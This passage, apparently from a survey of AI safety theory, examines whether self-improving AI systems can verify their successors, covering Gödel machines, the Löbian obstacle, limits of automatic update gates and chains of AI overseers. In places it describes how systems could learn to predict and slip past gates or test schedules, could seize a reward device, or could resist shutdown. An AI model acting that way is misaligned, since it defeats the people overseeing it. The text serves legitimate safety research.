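For example, makers might be able to check proofs at any gap, code up to a gap of 300 points, and advice on which research to pursue up to a gap of 100 points. If they need all three, they can check the system only up to a gap of 100 points. If they stop asking it for research advice and can keep it from influencing the research in other ways, the limit rises to 300. If they accept only proofs from it, they are limited only by the quality of their specifications. The formula also assumes that the makers have thought of every check they need, which becomes less likely as the system acquires abilities nobody has seen before.

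The makers can therefore raise the limit by giving the system less to do. This works well for a machine that proves theorems or writes verified software, but a seed AI has to design its own successor. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, whoever approves such a design, whether the seed AI or its makers, must do so without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. Even if the seed AI could use theorems about self-verification to prove something about its successor, people would still have to write the specification, and the successor would be better than they are at finding gaps in it.

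## Whether a self-improving system can verify its own successor

Once people can no longer check each new version, the seed AI would have to do it for them. In some ways it is better placed to do this, because it is only one step behind its successor, can read its own code, and can work through a proof a million lines long. But approving a successor much like itself comes close to proving that its own reasoning is sound, and logicians have known since the 1930s that a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

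### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and can use any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. The machine's makers supply *axioms*, statements it may assume without proof. These describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, what the makers know about the environment, and a *utility function*, a formula for how well the machine is doing. Under one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11.

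The proof searcher generates pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. Only six instructions can change the proof, and none of them can add a false step, so checking the result is trivial. The search continues until the machine proves that making a rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

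"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing the search. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine 5% faster but delete the proof searcher, while the unchanged machine might find a way to double its speed next week. The machine may make this rewrite only if it can prove that the 5% gain is worth more than what it might find by waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

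Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore improvements it cannot prove to be improvements, and a real one also has to ignore those whose proofs would take too much time or memory. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because he thinks people could not do much with such improvements either. That seems wrong, since engineers often adopt changes without proof because the new version did better in tests.

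The axioms about the environment are a bigger problem in practice. Schmidhuber allows them to be vague, stating only that the world follows one of a large set of probability distributions. But the vaguer they are, the less the machine can prove about what a rewrite will do. Nobody can write axioms that describe a hospital or a software company well enough to prove that a new neural network would do better there than the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-editing coding agent from 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but evaluates its edits by running them on programming tasks instead of proving that they help.

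Even a perfect Gödel machine would prove only that a change raises utility, not that the change is safe. Under the sample axiom, a rewrite that helped the robot seize the device that sends the 11s could count as a large improvement. The rewrite would be dangerous despite its valid proof, just as proof-checked code can meet its specification and still do harm if the specification is wrong.

### The Löbian obstacle

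A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher must determine whether it can rely on proofs the new searcher will find. This is difficult even if the new searcher uses the same axioms and rules.

Call the proof system *T*, and write □φ for "*T* has a proof of the statement φ". *T* is *sound* if everything it proves is true. A machine that reasons in *T* would like to prove this about *T*, which means proving

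□φ → φ ("if *T* proves φ, then φ is true")

for every statement φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ itself.

The proof is short. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence ψ that amounts to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". Assume that *T* proves □φ → φ, and reason inside *T*:

1. Suppose that *T* proves ψ.
2. Then *T* also proves that it proves ψ, because checking a finished proof is mechanical.
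3. From ψ and the fact that *T* proves ψ, *T* can derive φ. So *T* proves φ.
4. By the assumption, φ is true.

*T* has proved that if it proves ψ, then φ holds. This statement is ψ itself, so *T* has proved ψ. By the second and third steps, *T* can then prove φ.

If φ is "1 = 2", a system that proves "if I prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" also proves that 1 = 2. A consistent system can therefore confirm its own reliability only for statements it can prove anyway, which doesn't help with proofs that nobody has found yet.

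Suppose a seed AI, *A*, acts only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. It considers building a successor, *B*, that follows the same rule with the same *T*.

1. Building *B* is an action, so *A* must prove that it is safe. That requires a proof that everything *B* will do is safe.
2. *A* reads *B*'s code and proves that *B* acts only when *T* proves the action safe.
3. To conclude that the action *is* safe, *A* needs the statement "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", for every action *B* might take.
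4. By Löb's theorem, *A* has that statement only for actions that *T* can prove safe, and *A* does not know in advance which ones those are.

So *A* refuses to build *B*, although *B* is exactly as careful as *A*. *A* would refuse to build an exact copy of itself for the same reason. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the *Löbian obstacle*. The paper studies *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

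*A* could avoid the general statement by working out what *B* will do and proving each action safe. This would work if *B* could only ever take ten actions. It fails if *B* is smarter than *A*, because *A* cannot predict what *B* will do, just as Vinge could not write his story. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) named the problem after him in their technical report *Vingean Reflection*. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives their aim as ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions, even if those are far more intelligent than it is. *A* therefore has to argue from *B*'s general properties, such as its decision rule, but Löb's theorem blocks that kind of argument.

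The obstacle appears even when a system changes only part of itself. Suppose that *A* consists of a large program that suggests actions, with proofs that they are safe, and a small program that checks the proofs. *A* is deciding whether to replace the large program with a cleverer one and keep the same checker. Its makers would probably see no danger in this, since every action still has to pass the checker. But they are relying on their belief that *T* is sound, and *A* can't use that belief because it may act only on what it can prove in *T*.

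The obstacle limits only one way of reasoning about *B* and applies only to agents that insist on proof, so it is not evidence that *B* is dangerous. AI companies all approve new models without such proof. They run tests, monitor the results, and accept some chance of being wrong.

### What it costs to get round the obstacle

One solution is to give the parent a stronger proof system than its successor. *T*₁ is a base system *T*₀ plus the axiom that *T*₀ is sound, *T*₂ is *T*₁ plus the axiom that *T*₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in *T*₉₈. The hundredth successor reasons in *T*₀ and can't approve another in this way.

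The makers could start with *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and would probably never reach the end of the sequence. Everyday proofs about chips or software would be little affected, because they rarely depend on whether another proof system is sound. But the restriction is odd for a system meant to build better versions of itself, because it could never approve a successor whose logic is as strong as its own.

The makers could instead drop the demand that *A* prove *B* safe, and require it to prove only that *B* will never act without a proof of safety in *T* and will impose the same condition on its own successors. *A* can prove this by reading *B*'s code, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. The people who chose *T* are then the ones who have to trust that what *T* proves is true. This looks like a reasonable compromise for a seed AI that its makers want to keep under control, but no successor can ever improve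 the proof system, and if one of the original axioms about the world is false, every successor inherits the mistake.

Some formal systems let each generation trust the next without getting weaker, but they can fail in a different way, known as the *procrastination paradox*. For example, an agent might have the goal that somebody presses a button some day. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version has the same goal and will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it now. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday. Each version approves the next, but nobody ever presses the button, because their trust doesn't rest on anything that one of them actually does.

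A more radical change is to replace proof with probability. An agent can be 99.9% confident that what *T* proves is true without claiming to have proved it, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle, but it doesn't show that an agent would keep its safety properties as it changes. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to prove that some agents would.

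Demski and colleagues count an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self when it has the chance. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that plans in advance how it will respond to every situation it could face. If the environment rewards only what the agent does and not how its program works, then every plan that includes self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They are not satisfied with this result, because no real agent can work out its whole future in one enormous calculation.

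A more realistic theorem covers an agent that makes one decision at a time, but it holds only if certain situations are excluded. In one such situation, an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If the agent thinks that its other press will be red with probability *q*, pressing red is worth 5*q* dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*) dollars. Red is better whenever *q* is above two thirds. At *q* = 0.9, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green $1.

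If the agent can also use its first press to press green and rewrite itself so that it will press green again, it will do so, because that option is worth the full $10. To prove that an agent does not want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent never faces this kind of coordination failure with its other decisions. They admit that the agent's trust in itself then rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

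They also assume that self-modifications always do what the agent intends. Training a neural network is very different, because even the developers don't know exactly what a new round of training will change. A tiling theorem is also only about stability, so it would apply just as well to an agent with a harmful goal, which would keep that goal through every rewrite. Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches and think such theorems need much more work before anyone can draw much practical advice from them.

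A seed AI that reasons with probabilities no longer has to prove that its successor is safe, which is impossible. It has the ordinary task of justifying its 99.9% confidence, but the remaining 0.1% risk can add up over many successors.

### Alexander's descending series

Samuel Alexander, of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reached a different limit. His paper *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) defined a scale of intelligence on which an agent always ranks above any successor that it fully understands and trusts. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) gives a more readable version of his argument.

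His scale uses *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the smallest infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander represents ordinals as computer programs. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. One that prints only that program stands for 1, and one that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that runs forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω. In general, a program is a valid name for an ordinal if everything it prints is also a valid name, and it stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all those whose names it prints.

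An agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a valid name. Alexander argues that this measures something real about intelligence. Anybody can get from ω to ω + 1 and ω + 2 by repeatedly adding 1, but to get much further an agent has to notice the pattern and invent a way to name ordinals beyond it.

Suppose that an agent *X* creates a successor *Y*, knows *Y*'s code, and knows that *Y* is truthful, meaning that everything *Y* claims to know is true. Then *X* can write a program *P* that prints every ordinal name *Y* would ever come up with. *X* can write *P* without running *Y*, by pasting *Y*'s code into a larger program. Because *X* knows that *Y* is truthful, it knows that all these names are valid, and so it knows that *P* is a valid name too. *P* stands for an ordinal larger than any that *Y* can name, so *X* has a higher level than *Y*.

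If *Y* then creates a successor in the same way, the level falls again. A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, even from an infinite starting point. An agent at level ω could create a successor at any finite level, but a successor at level 1,000, for example, can have at most 1,000 further descendants. An agent can't avoid this limit by copying itself. The copy would have the same level, so the agent can't know both the copy's code and that the copy is truthful, for much the same reason that *T* can't prove itself sound.

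Alexander takes this as a reason to be sceptical about an intelligence explosion. The conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, because his agents have little in common with real systems. They know every logical consequence of what they know, and they never believe anything false. Language models make mathematical mistakes and contradict themselves, so a model that trains its successor has at best good evidence that the successor is truthful, not knowledge, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Alexander also points out that *Y* may be much faster than *X* and better at solving practical problems. A successor could rank lower on his scale and still design better chips, write better code and be better at fooling its checkers.

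He answers the objection that *Y* could get ahead of *X* by learning from experience after its creation. At any moment *Y* has made only finitely many observations, so somebody could report them all to *X*, and the proof would still hold. The argument is mathematically sound, but it assumes that the old version keeps receiving everything the new one observes. In practice, developers normally replace the old version.

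Even ideal agents have one way around the theorem. Two agents, *X* and *X*′, could each write half of *Y* and keep their half secret from the other. If they trust each other, they can both trust *Y*, but neither knows its full code, so *Y* may outrank both. Alexander compares this to what he calls the Knight-Darwin Law, a principle from biology that no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in each generation. However, if a single agent created both *X* and *X*′ and could work out *Y*'s code and truthfulness from theirs, *Y* still ranks below that agent.

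On Alexander's scale, a lone agent can create something above itself only if it lacks full knowledge of its successor's code or truthfulness, while two collaborating agents can do it by hiding the code from each other. This exception is uncomfortable for safety because makers who wanted to verify a successor would want the checker to see the whole program. Alexander suggests that people who fear losing control of AI might allow only a few kinds of it, or in the extreme case only one, because a single agent with no collaborators would be limited in what it could create.

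### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Companies that let AI systems improve their own code use an automatic *gate* rather than proofs about ordinals. The gate, such as a test suite or a reviewing model, accepts or rejects each proposed update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a gate can guarantee.

The gate that decides whether to accept an update should be *sound*, meaning it never accepts an update that is not an improvement, and *complete*, meaning it never rejects one that is. It must also always reach a decision in finite time. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can meet all three requirements for every possible update, even with an extremely simple definition of improvement. In their model, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise, so an update is an improvement if it raises the score from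 0 to 1.

To see why, suppose somebody claims to have such a gate, and the current program scores 0. We can write a candidate that first runs the gate on its own code, which is possible by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate prints 0 and scores 0, no better than the current program, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate prints 1 and scores 1, so the gate isn't complete.

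Moser and colleagues say openly that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953. That theorem rules out any program that always decides correctly whether other programs have a given behavioural property, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. It therefore covers safety as much as improvement. What the new paper adds is a series of attempts to escape:

- **Searching instead of judging.** The gate could look through a list of proposals and return just one improvement whenever the list contains one. This fails too, even if the gate can read the code of the program that makes the proposals, because that program can include a candidate whose behaviour depends on which proposal the gate returns.
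- **Tossing coins.** A gate that uses randomness, and has at most a one in three chance of error on every candidate, can't exist either. An ordinary program could go through all the possible coin tosses, add up the probabilities and take the more likely verdict, which would always be correct.
- **Keeping the gate secret.** This makes it harder for a proposer to find the update that defeats the gate, but that update still exists.
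- **Changing over time.** A gate with a memory can behave differently from one day to the next, but in every state there is some update that defeats it.

Safe self-improvement may still be possible. The theorem rules out a gate that is both sound and complete, but either property is easy to get without the other. A gate that rejects every update is sound. So is one that, like the Gödel machine, accepts an update only with a valid proof of improvement, provided that its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. But missing an improvement means less progress, while accepting a dangerous update may do much more harm, so the makers of a seed AI should be willing to give up completeness.

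The theorem also concerns the worst case. It guarantees that every gate fails on some update, but a real system may never propose that update. A gate could be wrong about only one in a million of the updates that a real system proposes and still be wrong about the self-referring one in the proof. The practical risk for makers depends on how the system produces its proposals. If it sees which updates the gate accepts, or reads the reviewer's comments, it can learn to predict the gate, and its later proposals will shift towards the gate's mistakes. Moser and colleagues note that their argument does not hold if the system produces updates with no information about the gate, but this is a severe restriction, since the system often learns to improve from the gate's feedback.

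The theorem doesn't apply to human reviewers, because they aren't programs that always halt with an answer. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. But people wouldn't necessarily do better than the gate, and they may well do worse once the updates are too complicated for them.

### When the score rises and the system gets worse

The result is different if the gate has a time limit. Suppose it runs each candidate for at most a fixed number of steps, considers a fixed number of candidates, and counts only improvements that show up within those limits. It can then test every candidate and accept exactly those that raise this *bounded score*.

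The candidate that defeated the earlier gate is now harmless. It has to run the gate inside itself, but the gate simulates whole candidates up to the time limit, so running it takes longer than the limit. The candidate runs out of time before it prints anything, and scores 0.

Testing every case is possible in principle but often not in practice. For a system that interacts with an environment, Moser and colleagues have to assume that the actions and observations are finite in number and that the gate can calculate the exact probability of each outcome. Even then, a system that can receive any of ten observations at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible histories. A computer that checked a billion histories a second would need about 3,200 years. Real gates check a sample, so their results have the usual uncertainty of testing.

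A more serious problem remains even if the gate works perfectly. It guarantees only that the bounded score goes up, while the score the makers care about may go down. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of updates.

Suppose a system has six tasks and the gate allows ten minutes for each. The original version solves all six but takes fifteen minutes on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast but, as a side effect, breaks another.

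| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and each one meets its standard. Yet the system can now solve only half of what it could solve at the start. With 600 tasks instead of six, the same pattern would allow 300 updates in a row that each look like an improvement.

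Nobody in this example is trying to cheat, and no program refers to itself. A rule that no task may get worse would not help, because the updates break only tasks that take longer than the gate's ten-minute limit, and those tasks already scored zero.

For safety, the "slow" column could stand for anything that a short test leaves out, such as how the system behaves in its third month of work or after it gains access to more computers. OpenAI's long-running model is a mild example, since it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. But the table proves only that such a decline is possible, not that it is likely. Moser and colleagues built the chain so that every update does harm beyond the limit that the gate tests. In real systems, changes that help within the limit may often help beyond it too.

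A longer test would have led the gate to reject the first update, because the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3 when given twenty minutes for each task. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a short time limit for routine updates and an occasional check with a much longer one. The longer check helps only if the makers keep an older version to compare against and are willing to go back to it. The same construction also works for any fixed limit. For example, a chain that starts with tasks taking twenty-five minutes gets past a twenty-minute test. A system that learned when the long tests take place might also adapt its proposals to the schedule, and it is an open question how fast the true score could then fall.

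## Whether many small checked steps add up to a safe large one

People may be able to check an AI slightly more capable than they are, and that AI can gather good evidence about a successor slightly more capable than itself, even if the Löbian obstacle rules out a proof. If people judge the first AI, the first AI judges the second, and so on, the series of checks might reach a system that no person could judge directly.

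### Armstrong's chain of AIs

Stuart Armstrong proposed such a chain in *Chaining God* (2008). An AI far more intelligent than any human is at the top, and a series of gradually less intelligent AIs connects it to people. In an early version of the LessWrong wiki's *AGI Chaining*, Alex_Altair explains that each AI makes its successor by improving a copy of itself, while the original stays at its current level so that it can still communicate with whoever is below it. In ordinary self-improvement, the new version replaces the old one, and nobody is left who understands both the new version and its makers.

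Armstrong argued that people are often hopeless at predicting the consequences of a decision but good at judging whether those consequences are acceptable. The top AI would therefore work out what would happen under a particular moral system, and people would decide whether they wanted that result. For example, someone who proposes a ban on all deception may not foresee that it would end surprise parties, but can easily say whether that matters.

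The method depends on an honest description of the consequences. If the top AI leaves out the one consequence people would object to, they can't discover the omission themselves. The AI just below has to notice it, and its warning has to reach people through every AI in between.

In a seminar abstract, Armstrong wrote that his approach reduces the hard problem of friendliness to the "somewhat easier problem of trust". People don't have to write down a complete set of human values in advance, because they keep judging the results as the chain grows. He also argued that the method would still work if the top AI had limited intelligence. He called the method imperfect because it aims for a very good, non-lethal outcome rather than the best one. He also called it political because the outcome depends on who makes the decisions along the way.

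The later version of *AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, summarises the drawbacks of chaining. Each AI can improve on its predecessor only as far as the predecessor can still understand it, so progress is slow. After a failure, the makers have to start again from a seed AI simple enough for people to understand. Armstrong also thought the chain would probably miss most of the best possible futures, because it would learn only from present human values.

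He considered several ways in which the chain might fail:

| What happens | What the makers can do |
|---|---|
| An AI reports that it, or another AI in the chain, is untrustworthy | Collect diagnostic information and start again |
| The chain passes its checks but behaves in an untrustworthy way | Start again |
| The chain keeps failing, or an AI reports that the chain is holding it back | Accept that limit, or accept an AI they cannot trust |
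| The chain resists a shutdown and succeeds | Negotiate and hope for the best |
| The chain breaks and nobody notices | Probably nothing |

Restarting deals only with the failures that the makers notice. Suppose that half of all chains go wrong somewhere and that the makers notice four out of five of these failures. If they restart each time they notice one, the chain they eventually keep has a one in six chance of being unsound, down from one in two. The remaining failures are all ones the makers missed, and Armstrong had no remedy for those.

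Later proposals use similar chains to train AI systems as well as check them. In iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes, developers combine answers to easier questions to create a training signal for a harder one. In recursive reward modelling, according to *Confirmation bias*, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly capable AIs. An error in one round can then become part of the training for the next.

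### What every link has to preserve

The case for trusting the whole chain is an argument by induction. It assumes that people correctly judge the first AI to be trustworthy, and that a trustworthy AI approves a successor only if the successor is trustworthy too. If both assumptions hold without exception, every AI in the chain is trustworthy, no matter how long the chain is.

The chain of checks fails if any AI in it is dangerous, or if a harmless one can't recognise a dangerous successor. To be trustworthy, each AI therefore has to be honest with its predecessor, able to judge its successor, and willing to reject that successor even when doing so stops all progress.

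The ability to judge could fade as the chain grows. Let *L*₁ be the limit of checking for people, *L*₂ the limit for the first AI, and so on. The most that a chain of *n* steps can climb is

*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ.

If every limit is 100 rating points, the chain can climb indefinitely. If the first limit is 100 points and each later one is 10% smaller than the one before, the chain can never climb more than 1,000 points in total, however many links it has. Nobody has measured whether the limits shrink. OpenAI's leaders say its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, but the monitors in a chain would become more capable too.

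The people at the bottom of the chain would also be basing their approval on explanations that each AI had simplified for the one below. If each simplification keeps 95% of what matters, about 60% is left after ten links and 8% after fifty.

Small changes in an AI's goals are harder to handle, because differences that are each too small to matter can add up to one that does. The example from Moser and colleagues, in which a system loses half its abilities through updates that all pass the gate, shows how this could happen. The makers could compare each successor with both the first AI and its immediate predecessor. But the first AI will understand less and less of what its distant successors do, so this comparison gets weaker as changes accumulate and the need for it grows.

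### How small risks add up

Real checks make mistakes, so the induction holds only with some probability. Suppose that one candidate in ten is unsafe and that the check misses one unsafe candidate in ten. Each step then has a 1% chance of letting an unsafe system through. If the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is

0.99^*n*.

If each step has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.90 for 10 steps and 0.37 for 100. After 69 steps, the chain is more likely to have failed than not. For a 99% chance of getting through 100 steps safely, the risk at each step would have to be about one in 10,000. The makers can't rely on a later check to repair an earlier mistake, because the unsafe system becomes the next checker.

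Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to a billion self-modifications in his objection to Fox and Sotala. If each modification has a one in a billion chance of distorting the system's goals, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. If the chance is one in 100 million, at least one distortion is practically certain. He thought that exact methods might preserve a system's goals through each rewrite with no chance of an accident, because a computer chip is a very predictable environment.

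The exact method could still be wrong, but all the rewrites share that risk, so it does not grow with their number. If there is a 1% chance that the method is wrong, and it otherwise never fails, a chain of 100 rewrites is as safe as a single one.

Ordinary checks probably fall somewhere in between. Makers who use the same tests at every step have the same blind spots each time, so failures will tend to occur together. This makes a long chain safer than the formula for independent steps suggests, but it also makes a good record less reassuring, because ninety-nine clean steps are little evidence about a fault that the tests could never have detected. If makers check whole versions rather than every small edit, the chain has far fewer than a billion steps, but each version may differ a lot from the last.

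### How large each step should be

Smaller steps are easier to check, but there are more of them. A simple model shows the trade-off. Let *g* be the whole gap that the chain has to cover, measured on a logarithmic scale, and let *n* be the number of equal steps. Every step carries a fixed risk *a*, for example from a mistake in running the tests, and an additional risk that grows with the square of the step size. The total is

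*n*(*a* + *b*(*g*/*n*)²).

Suppose the chain has to make a system ten times as capable, so *g* = ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and take *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.1.

| Steps | Gain at each step | Total fixed risk | Total risk from step size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900% | 0.1% | 53.0% | 53.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.5% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| 23 | 10.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 230 | 1% | 23% | 0.2% | 23.2% |

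The best number of steps is *g*√(*b*/*a*), which is 23 here. At that point, the fixed risk and the risk from step size are equal. With 230 steps, almost all of the risk comes from the number of checks, so larger steps would be safer. Adding up the risks slightly overstates the chance of failure. If the steps are independent, the 230-step chain has about a 21% chance of at least one failure.

The values of *a* and *b* are invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the additional risk grows with the square of the step size. If that risk only doubled whenever the step size doubled, dividing the gap into smaller steps would not reduce it. Each extra step would still add fixed risk, so a single leap would be best. The case for small steps therefore depends on the additional risk growing faster than the step size.

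The closest real data come from the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, who also studied *nested scalable oversight*, in which each model that passes a check becomes the next checker. Under their rating formula, the best number of steps depends on the quality of the check. In the earlier example, the check favours the checker by 1,000 points and loses one point of that advantage for every point of the gap. Suppose every new checker starts with the same advantage. If the total gap is 1,200 points, a single check succeeds 24% of the time. The chance that every check succeeds is 94% with six steps of 200 points and 90% with twenty-four steps of 50 points.

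If the checker has no advantage, a single check across 400 points succeeds only 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points lowers this to 6%, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed. Smaller steps raise the chance of success when the check is good but lower it when the check is bad. In the actual games, the estimated success rates across 400 points were low even with the best number of levels, so the checks were too unreliable to chain together.

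To choose a step size for a real seed AI, its makers would need to know how often their check misses unsafe systems at several different gaps. They could find out by deliberately building unsafe systems and having people check them without knowing which ones are unsafe. If one candidate in ten is unsafe, the example's fixed risk of 0.001 would require a check that misses only 1% of unsafe candidates. By the rule for clean trials, demonstrating that would mean catching 300 unsafe systems in a row, and the makers would have to repeat the exercise for each gap. They would also need to know whether the same kinds of fault escape at every step, and they would need a meaningful way to measure the gap.

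Even then, a small gain in ability does not always mean a small change in behaviour. A risk model based only on the capability gap would not have predicted the decline in honesty from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Chains without an end

If every step carries a fixed, independent risk of failure, however small, a chain of steps that continues forever will eventually fail. In a March 2026 preprint, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens examines whether a gate could limit the total risk and still let a system improve without end.

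Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the *n*th update if that update is unsafe, and let *t*ₙ be the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, so that the total risk is limited.
- *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + … is infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting safe updates.

A false-acceptance rate that stays at 1% fails the first condition because the sum over all steps is infinite. The sum is also infinite if the rate falls from 1% to a half of 1%, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. If the rate instead falls from 1% to a quarter of 1%, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, the sum is only about 1.6%. The second condition rules out a gate that is safe only because it rejects everything.

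The conditions conflict for gates that rely on statistical evidence. Suppose a gate scores every update and accepts those above a threshold, but the scores of safe and unsafe updates overlap. Raising the threshold keeps out more unsafe updates but also more safe ones. Scrivens proves that *t*ₙ can then be no larger than a constant times δₙ^β, where β is less than 1. For example, if δₙ falls as 1/*n*² and β is 0.75, *t*ₙ has to fall at least as fast as 1/*n*^1.5. That series has a finite sum, so the expected number of safe updates the gate accepts is finite, and improvement almost certainly stops.

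The effect is also large in a finite chain. In the following example, safe updates score on average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones, and the false-acceptance rates add up to 1.

| Updates | False-acceptance rate | Share of safe updates accepted | Number accepted if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 87 |

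Both conditions can hold if the gate never accepts an unsafe update and keeps accepting a fixed share of the safe ones. They can also hold if safe and unsafe updates don't overlap, perhaps because the makers allow changes only within a region they have already verified. Even a statistical gate with overlapping scores can meet both conditions in principle, if its false-acceptance rate falls just fast enough for the sum over all updates to be finite, as 1/(*n* ln² *n*) does. Scrivens' result therefore doesn't prove that endless safe improvement is impossible.

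Scrivens gives an example of a gate that makes no false acceptances. Suppose a robot's control program keeps it at least two metres from every obstacle, and each unit of change to the program's parameters can shift the robot's path by at most half a metre. Then any change of less than four units is safe, and the gate can accept it without running the new program.

That guarantee covers only the situations in which the makers measured the two metres. It also keeps every accepted version close to the original, so the system cannot get very far even if the gate approves a million updates. Scrivens refers to further work on chaining such regions together. To do that, the makers would have to establish a new safety margin around each new version, the same problem they face at every link of Armstrong's chain.

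Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small, old language model, by altering 147,456 of its adjustable numbers. All 50 altered versions inside the permitted region were safe, and the gate accepted 35% of safe changes overall. But "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original value, and a model that predicts text very well can still deceive people. The guarantee also depended on an estimate of how sensitive the model was to changes, which was used to set the size of the region.

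The two conditions don't quite match what a seed AI's makers need. A finite total can still be large, and it gives only some chance that no unsafe update ever gets through. The first condition is also stricter than necessary if unsafe proposals become rarer, because δₙ applies only to unsafe updates. The second condition counts safe updates whether or not they improve anything. The makers also don't need infinitely many safe updates, since a few dozen large improvements might take a system far beyond human ability. Scrivens accepts that a statistical gate may be good enough for a chain of up to about 100 steps with a generous risk budget.

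For a chain that short, the quality of the evidence matters more than the infinite sums. Suppose the makers want the false-acceptance rates over 100 updates to add up to only 1%. The gate will then accept 0.3% of safe updates if the average scores of safe and unsafe updates are one standard deviation apart, and 90% if they are five standard deviations apart. Scrivens reports a separation of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three physical systems, but nobody knows the figure for successive versions of a frontier AI model. The separation also probably changes as the system improves, although the main theorem assumes it stays the same.

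### AI systems that do alignment research

The evidence available in a chain could improve if its AIs did alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raises this possibility and notes that frontier models already help to develop their successors. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that, with minimal human help, reduced sycophancy, political bias and some other faults in language models.

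A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small language models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception, power seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

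Each agent reads earlier research, proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then has about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents share their results and try again for up to 48 hours. The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method closes, combined across benchmarks by a geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

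The best methods reduced all ten faults without much loss of general ability. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models almost always did better in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find methods that worked beyond it.

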